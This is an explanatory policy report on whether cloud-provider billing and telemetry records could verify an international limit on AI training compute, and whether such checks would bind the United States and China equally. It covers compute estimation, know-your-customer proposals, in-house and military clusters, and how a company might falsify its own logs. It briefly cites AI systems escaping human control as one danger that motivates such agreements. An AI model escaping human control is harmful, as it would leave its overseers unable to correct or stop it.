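# Whether verification based on cloud records would bind rival states equally under an AI training agreement

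## What cloud records can show about AI training

AI companies train their most capable models on thousands of specialised chips at once, and many rent those chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. To bill its customers, a cloud company has to record who they are and how much computing power they use. Some proposals for an international limit on AI training would use these records to check that developers keep to the limit. But developers and governments can also train on their own chips, and then no outside company has billing records of the training. Whether such checks would bind rival states equally, above all the United States and China, depends a good deal on who owns the chips in each country.

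As of December 2026, no international agreement limits AI training. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in September that President Trump had rejected a slowdown on the grounds that America must stay ahead of China. The executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only two would require compute providers, which supply AI developers with large amounts of computing power, to check who their customers are.

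### Training compute and the need for clusters

During training, a model learns from data by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters. Software runs text or other data through the model, measures the error in its output, slightly adjusts the parameters, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

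*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends that regulators use a rule of thumb to estimate the training compute of most language models. The rule is to multiply the number of parameters in use by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, this gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A more detailed calculation gives a figure only about 6 percent higher.

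Training runs of this size require thousands of chips. The Nvidia H100, which analysts often use as a yardstick, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format most common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, a single H100 would take almost 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a leading run at two to four months. To finish that quickly, developers split the work across many chips running in parallel. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. The chips must keep exchanging results, so developers join them with very fast networks into clusters, usually on one site.

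The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, Epoch AI expects either compute to grow more slowly or developers to use more chips, perhaps by spreading one run over several clusters.

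*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names two dangers that could lead even rival powers to cooperate: models that make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, and systems that escape human control. It adds that a state may refuse to hold back if it cannot trust the others to do the same. A treaty could in principle limit dangerous abilities directly, but even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify. Computing power is easier to check, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, because large-scale training needs a great deal of it, in physical equipment that outsiders can detect and count. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share.

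Training compute is only a rough measure of a model's ability. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, and developers now also get better answers by letting a trained model compute for longer before it replies. Any compute threshold in a treaty would therefore need regular revision. Governments have used such thresholds anyway. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶.

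### What a provider knows without reading the code

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the data cloud companies hold. It draws on the privacy policies of six commercial providers, large and small, and on interviews with people in the industry. Providers already collect almost everything it lists, either for billing or to keep the machines running.

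Cloud records can help identify the customer. They include its legal name and address, its bank or card details, its tax number, and the internet addresses from which its staff log in. A customer can falsify much of this. For very large accounts, a provider might have to find out who ultimately owns the company that signed the contract, as banks do for high-risk clients. This is laborious, but few customers would need such a check because few rent enough chips to train a leading model.

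Billing data are harder to fake. The provider knows the type and number of chips it assigned to a customer and for how long, so it can calculate the total chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour). This figure comes from the provider's own systems, and Heim and colleagues judge that a customer would find it very difficult or impossible to alter. They also think it is enough for a first screening. In 2024, a customer that asked for tens of thousands of AI chips connected by a shared, fast network was much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run.

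Providers also watch how the machines behave. They measure power use and the traffic between machines, and some record how hard each chip is working. Large-scale training leaves a recognisable pattern in these readings:

- tens of thousands of chips work on the same job at a fairly constant rate;
- the machines exchange data among themselves in regular patterns;
- little traffic passes between the cluster and the internet while the run lasts.

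Inference, the running of a finished model to answer users' requests, draws power differently from training. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers in which training produced large power peaks on many machines at once. That left the operator with only about 3 percent spare power capacity for safely adding servers, compared with about 21 percent for inference.

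Software can automatically distinguish AI training from other work, at least on a small scale. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports doing so correctly about 98 percent of the time, using routine chip readings in tests on one to eight chips. This is harder on a commercial cluster with tens of thousands of chips and many kinds of customers. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator.

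Cloud providers generally do not inspect customers' code or data, and they state this in their contracts. Cloud records therefore cannot show what data a model was trained on or whether its developer ran a particular safety test. They suit rules on the amount of training compute better than most other AI rules, because checking compute requires much less information.

### From chip-hours to training compute

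To turn a bill into an estimate of training compute, one multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of use

A customer that rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days is billed for 86.4 million chip-hours, or about 3.1 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. If each chip ran at its full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second throughout, the total would be 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Actual totals are always lower because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 percent of the maximum, the estimate is about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly above the former US reporting threshold of 10²⁶.

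Estimates of training compute depend heavily on what share of their peak speed the chips reach. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as the usual range for language models, so the same billed chip-hours could mean anything from 0.6 × 10²⁶ to 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A treaty limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall within that range, and chip-hours alone could not show whether the customer had broken it. A provider that records how busy the chips were can narrow the range. The number format adds some uncertainty too, since an H100 runs about twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in the usual 16-bit one, and a provider that does not read the code may not know which the customer chose.

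Estimates of training compute from chip-hours hold up reasonably well against published cases. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an official worked example in which 370,000 hours on H100s come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, implying that the chips ran at just under half their peak speed. For Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would need about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well within the normal length of a run. A regulator could also compare the chip-hour estimate with one based on the model's parameters and training tokens, and the two rarely differ by more than a factor of two. But developers regard the parameter and token counts as trade secrets, and cloud bills don't include them.

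A larger problem is that chip-hours measure everything a customer did. Someone with 40,000 chips might carry out one big training run or ten small ones, or spend the whole 90 days answering users' questions. The bill gives an upper limit on the size of the largest run, but a big developer's largest run may be far smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development on one side and inference on the other. In 2024, most of the computing power for research and development went to experiments, and less went to final training runs. So the provider also needs usage patterns to work out which chip-hours belonged to one run. If a developer divides a run between two providers, each sees only its own part, and someone has to combine the records.

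### Who holds the records

All of this assumes that the provider and the customer are separate. Heim and colleagues use "compute provider" more broadly, to include firms that supply computing power only to their own staff, so that a company could not escape the rules by calling its use internal. But whether anyone other than the developer can vouch for the figures still depends on who owns and runs the chips.

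| Arrangement | Who holds the records | Is the holder independent of the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute rented from a commercial cloud | The cloud company | Usually, though close partnerships can weaken this |
| In-house cluster, which a company owns and uses for its own AI work | The developer or its parent company | No |
| State-owned cloud, which a government controls but which rents to customers | The cloud business | Independent of a private customer, but not of the government |
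| Government cluster, which a ministry, public laboratory or military runs for its own use | The body that runs it | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly fall under the first arrangement, since they own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory fall under the second, because their parent companies, Google and Meta, own the chips. Google is also a hyperscaler, one of the few companies with very large fleets of data centers, and rents computing power to others. So a private company can be its own provider. Such a company will still have records, because nobody runs a cluster of that size without logging which team used which chips and at what cost. But the company under inspection wrote those logs, and Erben and colleagues accept that a provider's data may be worth less when the provider and developer belong to the same firm.

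One owner can appear in two rows if it both trains its own models and rents out chips. SpaceX's AI division trains its own models, but the company has also begun to rent out some of its capacity, and Epoch AI names Anthropic and Google among its customers. An inspector would find an ordinary customer account for Anthropic's share of the chips, but only internal logs for the chips SpaceX uses itself.

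A state-owned cloud business should have customer records too, because it has to know whom to charge, for how many chips and for how many hours. It also needs the same readings of power and network traffic as a commercial cloud to keep its machines running. This is an inference from how the business works, since the six providers whose policies Heim and colleagues read were commercial firms, but it is hard to see how a state-owned cloud could operate otherwise. A foreign government might still doubt that it would see the true records, because the state that controls the cloud would also be a party to the agreement.

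A government cluster has no customers to bill. The laboratory or military unit that runs it presumably logs who used the machines, but it may keep those logs secret, and no business outside the state has a copy.

A cluster under any of the four arrangements can be declared, meaning that a state has formally reported it to the other parties as being on its territory or under its control. An undeclared cluster is large enough for the agreement to cover, but no state has reported it.

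## The case for starting with cloud providers

Commercial cloud companies already keep records of other firms' AI training, and a government can legally require them to hand those records over. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) built on that fact, proposing that the US government make compute providers check the identity of their largest customers, as banks must under know-your-customer rules.

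The proposal grew out of a gap in American export controls. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips through the cloud. Some members of Congress wanted to ban such rentals. Egan and Heim thought a ban would make American cloud companies lose business and push China to build its own capacity or find it elsewhere. They preferred to allow the rentals under supervision, partly because a rented chip, unlike an exported one, stays with the provider, who can see how much the customer uses and cut off access at any moment.

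### How the checks would work

The scheme would cover customers whose training compute passed a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting it near the compute used to train the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Few customers would reach the threshold unexpectedly, because an order of that size costs tens of millions of dollars and buyers usually have to negotiate it with a sales team. The provider would warn the rest at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached it without passing the checks would lose access.

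The checks follow banking practice. The provider would ask a company for proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and of the people who ultimately own or control it, and the purpose of the computing. It would compare later use with the stated purpose and report to the government any customer that fitted a high-risk profile, such as one on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions.

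Heim and colleagues, a team that included both Egan and Heim, widened the idea in 2024 from customer checks to four roles for providers:

- Securing: the provider guards its buildings, machines and networks, which helps to prevent the theft of trained models.
- Record keeping: it retains data on customers and their use of chips, and gives them to the authorities when the law requires.
- Verifying: it actively compares what customers report with what its own systems show.
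- Enforcing: it limits or ends access for customers that break the rules, or withholds chips until a developer proves that it has notified the government of a large run.

Providers could take up some of these roles sooner than others. Heim and colleagues rate record keeping and closing customers' accounts as highly feasible because providers already do both. Current security is probably good enough against opportunistic thieves but not against a state's hackers. Record keeping and verification matter most for a limit on training compute, and enforcement would let a government quickly stop a training run that broke the limit.

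### Why begin there

The first advantages of starting with cloud providers are low cost and speed. Providers collect most of the data anyway, so a government could begin without new hardware while engineers develop more ambitious ways of checking AI training.

The rules would also affect very few companies. According to Egan and Heim, a threshold at the level of GPT-4 would have covered only a handful of models in 2023, and a developer able to spend an estimated $50 million on a training run could afford to comply. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, but they have to screen millions of ordinary account holders. Egan and Heim expected AI customers to fall either far below the threshold or clearly above it, so providers would rarely have to judge borderline cases. But training runs keep growing, and a fixed threshold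 would cover more customers each year, so Egan and Heim recommended that the government review it regularly.

A provider can also give regulators a second source of evidence. Heim and colleagues point out that governments otherwise depend largely on what developers report about themselves, and developers have growing incentives to obscure the facts. For example, a developer might rent enough chips for one very large run and tell the regulator that it trained several small models. The bill would not show which was true, but the provider's readings can show whether the chips worked in separate groups or all on a single job. If the readings contradict the developer's account, the provider alerts the regulator. To hide a large run, a developer would then need the provider to lie too, and to make its bills, accounts and machine logs match the false report. Heim and colleagues compare this to a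 tax audit, in which the authorities need not examine every record as long as they can ask for any of them when something looks wrong.

Cloud providers are not impartial, though, because the developers they would report on are their paying customers. Egan and Heim draw a lesson from banking. For more than a decade after 1972, American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. In 1985 a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split larger sums across days or accounts. An AI developer could likewise divide a training run among several providers. To catch this, Egan and Heim want providers to share information about large customers, and they mention cryptographic methods that could help them do so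 without exposing private data. American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so Congress or the regulators might have to permit it explicitly.

### How far American records reach

American cloud companies also run data centers in many other countries, which extends the reach of any rule the US government places on them. A state normally regulates what happens on its own territory, but international law also recognises a nationality principle, under which a state may regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. An American company that runs a data center in Spain must obey Spanish law there, but the US government can also order it to keep records on its Spanish customers and send those records to the United States. The United States passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after having trouble obtaining data that American providers stored in other countries. China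 also has laws that require its companies to answer government requests for data, wherever they store it.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how much of the world's computing power this principle could cover. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about national computing projects for each of 193 countries. They then worked from the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and reviewed every entry by hand. They identified 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. Few projects publish their number of chips, so the team used investment as a stand-in for computing power.

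| Who operates the data center | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese companies, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% |
| Other companies operating in their home country | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | Negligible |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but theirs were much larger than average. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share of the value rose to 56 percent. Where the team could identify an operator, American companies accounted for about three-quarters of the value.

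These figures are rough. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, so the list misses construction announced since then. Richardson and colleagues also warn that some governments deliberately say little about their computing projects, that the gaps are worst for China, and that the true share of Chinese operators is probably higher. Their definition of an operator also poses a problem for anyone who wants cloud records, because it includes companies that run a building as well as those that provide cloud services. For example, they list Equinix as an American operator, though it mainly leases space and power to customers that bring their own machines. Such companies can measure electricity use but do not bill by the chip-hour.

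Using the 48 percent figure, the team estimates that American authority could extend to about 76 percent of the world's computing power. It starts from an estimate that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States and adds 48 percent of the remaining 46. The calculation assumes that the sample represents the rest of the world, including China. If a third of the capacity outside the United States were in China and American firms ran none of that third, the same calculation would give about 69 percent. Either share would be impressive for an American regulator, but neither is much help in judging what a regulator could learn about training inside China.

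A legal claim also does not guarantee control, because the host country may make a competing claim. Richardson and colleagues stress this risk, and say the outcome then depends on diplomacy, the company's cooperation and each government's power to enforce its orders. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues expect records on large AI customers to cause less trouble, because European privacy law mainly protects individuals and these customers are companies.

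### What Washington has tried to require

The United States has tried to make some of these records compulsory. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, as a defence against hackers. President Biden's order of October 2023 added reports on foreign customers that train large models, and separately required American companies to report their own large computing clusters. In January 2024 the department published its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) to carry out both orders' provisions on foreign customers.

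The draft rule would have required cloud companies to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and the internet addresses it logged in from. They would also have had to identify anyone who exercised substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it, and to keep all these records for at least two years after the account closed. The rule would have covered foreign branches of American companies, and foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run similar checks.

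A separate clause would have required cloud companies to report to the department any deal that could lead a foreign customer to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. A company would have had 15 days from learning of such a deal to file the report, which would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the security measures protecting the finished model. The department left the technical definition of such a model to later notices.

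The rule never got past the draft stage, as far as the public record shows. The AGORA database of AI laws, which holds a copy of the Department of Commerce's text from March 2025, lists it as proposed and not enacted. By then Biden's order, the basis for the training reports, was no longer in force. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill to let cloud companies voluntarily tell the department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. The bill also suggests that no reporting duty exists, since lawmakers would have had less reason to write it if companies already had to report.

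The Remote Access Security Act would instead use export controls. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the Commerce bureau that runs these controls does not regard cloud services as exports. The bill would let the bureau require licences when a foreign person uses controlled chips over a network from another location, but only where the government found that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and that it went to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law by 25 June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

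All three measures concern foreign customers, and the draft rule exempted any account whose holder and owners were all American. Under an agreement between Washington and Beijing, China would chiefly want to know what American developers were training on American clouds, which these measures do not cover. Heim and colleagues recommended that the United States extend customer checks to its own leading developers, but neither the draft rule nor the two bills would require a cloud company to report on those developers to anyone.

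### When the provider and the developer are the same company

In 2023, Egan and Heim left the question of in-house clusters largely open. They thought it could be desirable for big technology companies to monitor and record their own use, but called for more research and expected that the president would probably need a new executive order to require it. A year later, Heim and colleagues described a scheme that does cover such companies. They acknowledged that when the provider and the developer are one firm or close financial partners, both gain from rapid progress in AI and have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They cited Google and the partnerships between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon.

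They propose outside scrutiny to make up for the lack of an independent witness. Government inspectors would spot-check providers, with a registry of advanced chip sales and transfers to help them find undeclared equipment. Employees could report violations through a whistleblower scheme, for which Egan and Heim suggest cash rewards like those in American money-laundering law. In the longer term, Heim and colleagues want standing requirements for how providers are run, like the prudential rules that bank supervisors use. To keep its operating licence or its access to the best chips, a provider would have to show that it was independent enough of its customers. Antitrust authorities could also limit the partnerships that most encourage collusion.

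Some of these remedies suit partnerships better than in-house clusters. A regulator can require Microsoft to keep its cloud records out of OpenAI's reach, but a company that trains on its own chips has no outside customer to keep the records from. Verification there would have to rely mostly on inspectors and whistleblowers, and much of the appeal of starting with cloud providers was that it required neither.

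### When the verifier is a rival state

Both proposals were mainly plans for domestic regulation. Egan and Heim addressed their recommendations to the US government, and Heim and colleagues used American law as their case study. They discuss international cooperation chiefly as a way to stop customers from moving to countries with looser rules. Heim and colleagues suggest a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering, and raise the possibility of reserving advanced chips for countries that join. They leave the question of how states would verify one another to further research.

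Cloud records are much better evidence against a company that cheats on its own than against a state that cheats. A domestic regulator can demand a provider's records, fine it for false ones and take away its licence, but a rival state has none of these powers. It would receive the records from the government whose compliance it wanted to check, or from a company that answers to that government. Suppose an American developer broke an agreed limit without telling anyone. Cloud records would help Washington catch it, and Washington could show Beijing the evidence. But if Washington had secretly approved the run, it could press the provider to withhold or alter the record, and Beijing could not tell from the record alone. The same is true with the countries reversed.

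The domestic remedies become less effective in the same way. An employee may earn a reward for reporting a violation to the national regulator but risks prosecution as a spy for reporting it to a foreign rival. Spot checks by American officials would reassure Beijing only if its own inspectors, or neutral ones, could take part. Prudential rules can separate a provider from a developer, but not from the state that writes the rules.

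Sharing the records would also carry risks, because they show how much computing power each developer has and when it trains. Heim and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to misuse such access. They cite China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges companies to help the intelligence services on request, and American surveillance orders in 2022 that covered at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They suggest that between allies, the provider could report to the customer's own government, which would pass on part of the information. Between rivals, this arrangement would send the records to the government under suspicion. Heim and colleagues are more hopeful about confidential computing, in which protected areas of a chip let a customer prove one fact about its work without revealing the rest. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested it for this purpose on commercial systems.

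A cloud record can count as evidence against a state only when a developer rents from a foreign company. If a Chinese developer trains a model at an American company's data center in a third country, the American company holds the records and Beijing cannot easily change them. Washington could ask for them without a treaty. China has the same advantage over anyone who rents from Alibaba or Huawei abroad, though Richardson and colleagues found Chinese operators in fewer countries, mostly in Africa and South Asia. A government that wanted to keep such records from a rival could tell its developers to rent at home.

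## The objection that cloud records would bind only one side

Because in-house and government clusters leave no cloud records, an agreement could set the same limit for two countries and still make violations much easier to notice in one of them. The objection runs as follows:

Premise 1: One state's developers train their most capable models on rented compute.

Premise 2: The rival state's most capable models come from clusters that their developers, or the state itself, own and run.

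Premise 3: Cloud records are the main evidence that the parties use to check the limit.

Conclusion: Large training runs are visible in the first state and invisible in its rival.

The first state is usually the United States and the rival China, but the argument works equally well if the two are swapped. Its conclusion needs all three premises.

If American developers also trained on their own chips, cloud records would cover neither country's largest runs, which would remove the imbalance but also most of the verification. A mix of renting and owning would be more awkward, because the checks would fall unevenly on American competitors, even without considering China. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, while Google and Meta own theirs.

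If Chinese developers also rented computing power, developers in both countries would leave records, and it would matter who held them. A Chinese company that rents from Alibaba leaves its records within Beijing's reach, just as an American company that rents from Amazon leaves its records within Washington's. But if Chinese developers rented from American companies, the imbalance would run against China, because Washington could obtain the records of both countries' developers and Beijing could obtain neither.

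If cloud records were only one source of evidence among several, inspectors or sensors could examine an in-house cluster that those records don't cover. Most detailed proposals combine sources in this way. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the two with customer checks also provide for on-site inspectors. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, none of which relies on customer records: security features in chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors for signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

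A broader plan can still face the objection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), one of the two proposals with customer checks, would make large compute providers verify their biggest users and keep logs for regulators to inspect. The providers it names as examples, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are all American. Koopmanschap and Barten list no method in it for finding hidden clusters.

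Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cloud records as usable today, whereas meters built into chips would need 18 months to four years of development and perhaps four more years to become widespread. An agreement signed soon might therefore rely on cloud records for most of a decade, even if its designers meant them as a stopgap. But Ansari also rates physical inspection as usable today, so negotiators who relied on cloud records alone would do so for political rather than technical reasons, since inspectors are more intrusive.

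The premises also need a small correction, because they describe where developers train now, and a government that planned to break the limit would pick the cluster that left the fewest traces. One cluster of about 32,000 H100s, running for 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed, would be enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A country whose developers rented nine-tenths of their chips could still break a limit set at that level if the remaining tenth included such a cluster. This makes the objection harder to confine to China, because Google could do the same.

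Finally, the conclusion assumes that Beijing would believe American records, even though it would receive them through Washington. An American negotiator might answer that the imbalance would remain in another form, because American companies would face real scrutiny from their own government, while Chinese companies would face only as much as Beijing chose to apply.

### American developers on record, Chinese clusters off it

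The imbalance could hurt the United States in two ways. Washington would hand over sensitive details of its developers' computing and get little comparable information in return, and China could train past the limit while American developers kept to it. Baker and colleagues point out that, for some risks, restraint by one side puts that side at a disadvantage and does little for anyone's safety. If an AI system escaped human control and caused damage worldwide, the harm would be much the same whichever country had trained it.

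American politicians do voice the general fear that limits on AI would bind only their side, though none of the people cited here was talking about cloud records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President Vance, who wondered whether China would pause too when an interviewer asked him about pausing dangerous AI development. Baker and colleagues report that technology lobbyists told Congress that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. They add that the Chinese government backed away from its own stricter proposals amid arguments that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

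The complaint that cloud records would miss some clusters comes from researchers who study verification. Ansari calls incomplete coverage the main limitation of cloud records, because each provider's records cover only its own service and none cover computing that an organisation does on its own premises. Checks on bank customers work because money passes through banks, but a developer with its own chips does not need a cloud provider. Ansari therefore rates cloud records as a strong fit for domestic regulation, usable with caveats between two states, and of limited use for a multilateral treaty.

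Military clusters make the gap more serious. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes monitoring devices that would sit beside AI chips and report on their work. It suggests that installing them in government or even military data centers could matter more for international verification than installing them in commercial ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centers out of sensitive military sites altogether, because inspectors there might see secrets unrelated to AI, but a state that wanted to avoid inspection would have reason to put its data centers on those sites.

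A Chinese negotiator could make the same complaint about the United States. Tan (2026) mentions in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that the Pentagon uses advanced AI chips in its work on automated targeting. Amazon's records would not show any cluster the Pentagon runs for itself, just as Alibaba's would not show one run by the Chinese army.

### What American companies know about everyone else

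Other governments have reason to think cloud records would favor the United States. A developer in Paris or Jakarta that rents from an American company gives that company a record of its training, and the US government has two legal ways to obtain it. The CLOUD Act covers serious criminal or terrorism investigations (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect intelligence about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. The intelligence law seems more relevant, because training a large model is not a crime. The US government used it for the 2022 orders to Microsoft that Heim and colleagues cite as a source of distrust.

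China's 2017 National Intelligence Law gives Beijing comparable power over Chinese companies, but those companies control far fewer machines used by foreign customers. In Richardson and colleagues' sample, American companies ran 48 percent of data center projects outside the United States by value, while Chinese companies working outside China ran about 1 percent. American companies were the only identified operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight. Chinese projects are probably undercounted, but the undercount would have to be very large to close the gap.

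Some American analysts describe this position as an asset. Tan writes that unregulated cloud access gives Washington "a window into the activities of Chinese tech companies", but he leaves open how valuable that intelligence is. He thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries because they know American agencies can collect more inside the United States. If he is right, these companies already treat American cloud records as a way for a rival to watch them.

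The 2024 draft rule on foreign customers did little to make cloud records look neutral, because it would have sent reports to Washington and offered other governments nothing in return. In Tom's Hardware's *U.S takes the China chip war to the next level*, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, names China among those the United States could not allow to train models on its clouds. A Bloomberg story in Fortune (2024) pointed out that Washington could use the reporting requirements to cut off a major way for Chinese companies to access AI chips.

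Beijing's public reply concerned the loss of access. When a Bloomberg reporter asked about the plan at a briefing on 29 January 2024, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin said that AI called for a coordinated international response, "not decoupling, severing of chains or fence-building", and urged Washington to respect fair competition, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on January 29, 2024* (2024). He did not mention surveillance or the verification of any agreement. A year later, China Daily's *China says to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions* (2025) reported that China's Commerce Ministry had accused Washington of "extending extraterritorial jurisdiction", but over a rule on exports of chips and models. These statements show that Beijing objects to American control over access and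 to the reach of American law. Beijing plausibly also objects to American agencies reading Chinese companies' cloud records, but neither ministry said so on these occasions.

French critics came closer to the concern about who holds the records. According to Allison and Triolo, a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American reporting scheme threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere. The CLOUD Act had already caused a political backlash in France. Allison and Triolo also describe unease in Europe and Asia about depending on American cloud companies, three of which had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2024. They expected some governments to worry that Washington could order a cloud company to drop a customer without explaining why. Tan expects similar objections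 from Southeast Asian countries, which would lose revenue while the United States gained more authority over data centers on their soil.

Governments cannot solve the problem just by requiring data centers to be at home, because an American company may run the building or the cloud service inside it. Brackett (2025) argues more generally in *Cloudbusting* that governments should not start with rules about location, but should set criteria that verifiably improve security. Better security would help against hackers and prying cloud staff, but it would not by itself release a company from a lawful order to hand over its billing records.

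Allison and Triolo suggest instead that developers report large training runs to their own governments, which would exchange selected facts under agreed criteria. American cloud companies would confirm only that a customer had filed its report. Washington would no longer routinely receive sensitive details about foreign companies, and Allison and Triolo think Beijing would be more likely to join such a scheme than one run from Washington. But each government would be reporting on its own developers, and outsiders could confirm a filing only when the developer rented computing power from a foreign company. Since American companies do most of that business, most of the confirmations would come from them.

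The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) addresses the same imbalance differently. Its technical body would give all declarations, monitoring data and inspection results to both the United States and China, and each would run its own verification effort. This would prevent Washington from keeping that evidence to itself. But if the shared data contained only cloud records, both governments would learn a great deal about companies that rent computing power and nothing about clusters whose owners train on them. American intelligence agencies could also still use their powers over American cloud companies to obtain information that was never shared.

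The two complaints can reinforce each other. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight by one country alone could push customers towards places with looser rules, and Tan notes that foreign data centers might turn to Chinese chips to avoid American requirements. When a developer leaves an American cloud for its own cluster, it becomes harder for Washington to watch, and the move also removes one of the few records that Beijing could not have altered. Using cloud records against foreign customers would thus make those records less useful for checking a treaty.

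### Counting in-house operators as providers

Supporters of cloud-based checks can reply that the missing clusters also have providers under the broad definition that Heim and colleagues use. Google and Meta would then have the same record-keeping duties for their clusters as Amazon would for its cloud, and so would a Chinese company that trained on its own chips.

President Biden's 2023 order took a step in this direction by requiring American companies to report any cluster they owned that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s, if its network was also fast enough. The duty depended on the size of the cluster, so a company could not avoid it by keeping all the chips for itself. But the reports covered only a cluster's existence, location and total computing power, and verifying a limit on training also requires evidence of what the chips did. Ansari adds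 that nobody ever tested how accurate such reporting would be if companies were determined to deceive.

Extending the duty would not make the resulting records equally trustworthy. Two companies with opposing interests have to agree on a cloud bill, since the customer does not want to pay for chips it never used and the provider does not want to give chip-hours away. When one company is both provider and customer, a false log need not cost anyone money, and the company also controls the power and network traffic readings that might expose it.

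Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses them all for 90 days on a single training run. At 40 percent of peak speed, the run takes 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about three times a limit of 10²⁶. The company then falsifies its logs to show only 30,000 chips training a model, which would come to about 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the other 70,000 answering users' questions. An inspector who counts the chips afterwards will find 100,000, matching the logs. If the chips were rented, the cloud company's own readings could reveal the false logs, but here the only readings belong to the company that falsified them.

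Auditors could help, but they also depend on material the company supplies. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate audits of the capacity cloud providers supply to customers as only moderately effective. They also warn that companies can forge export documents or hide behind obscure corporate structures, so checking documents alone works mainly against less sophisticated cheats.

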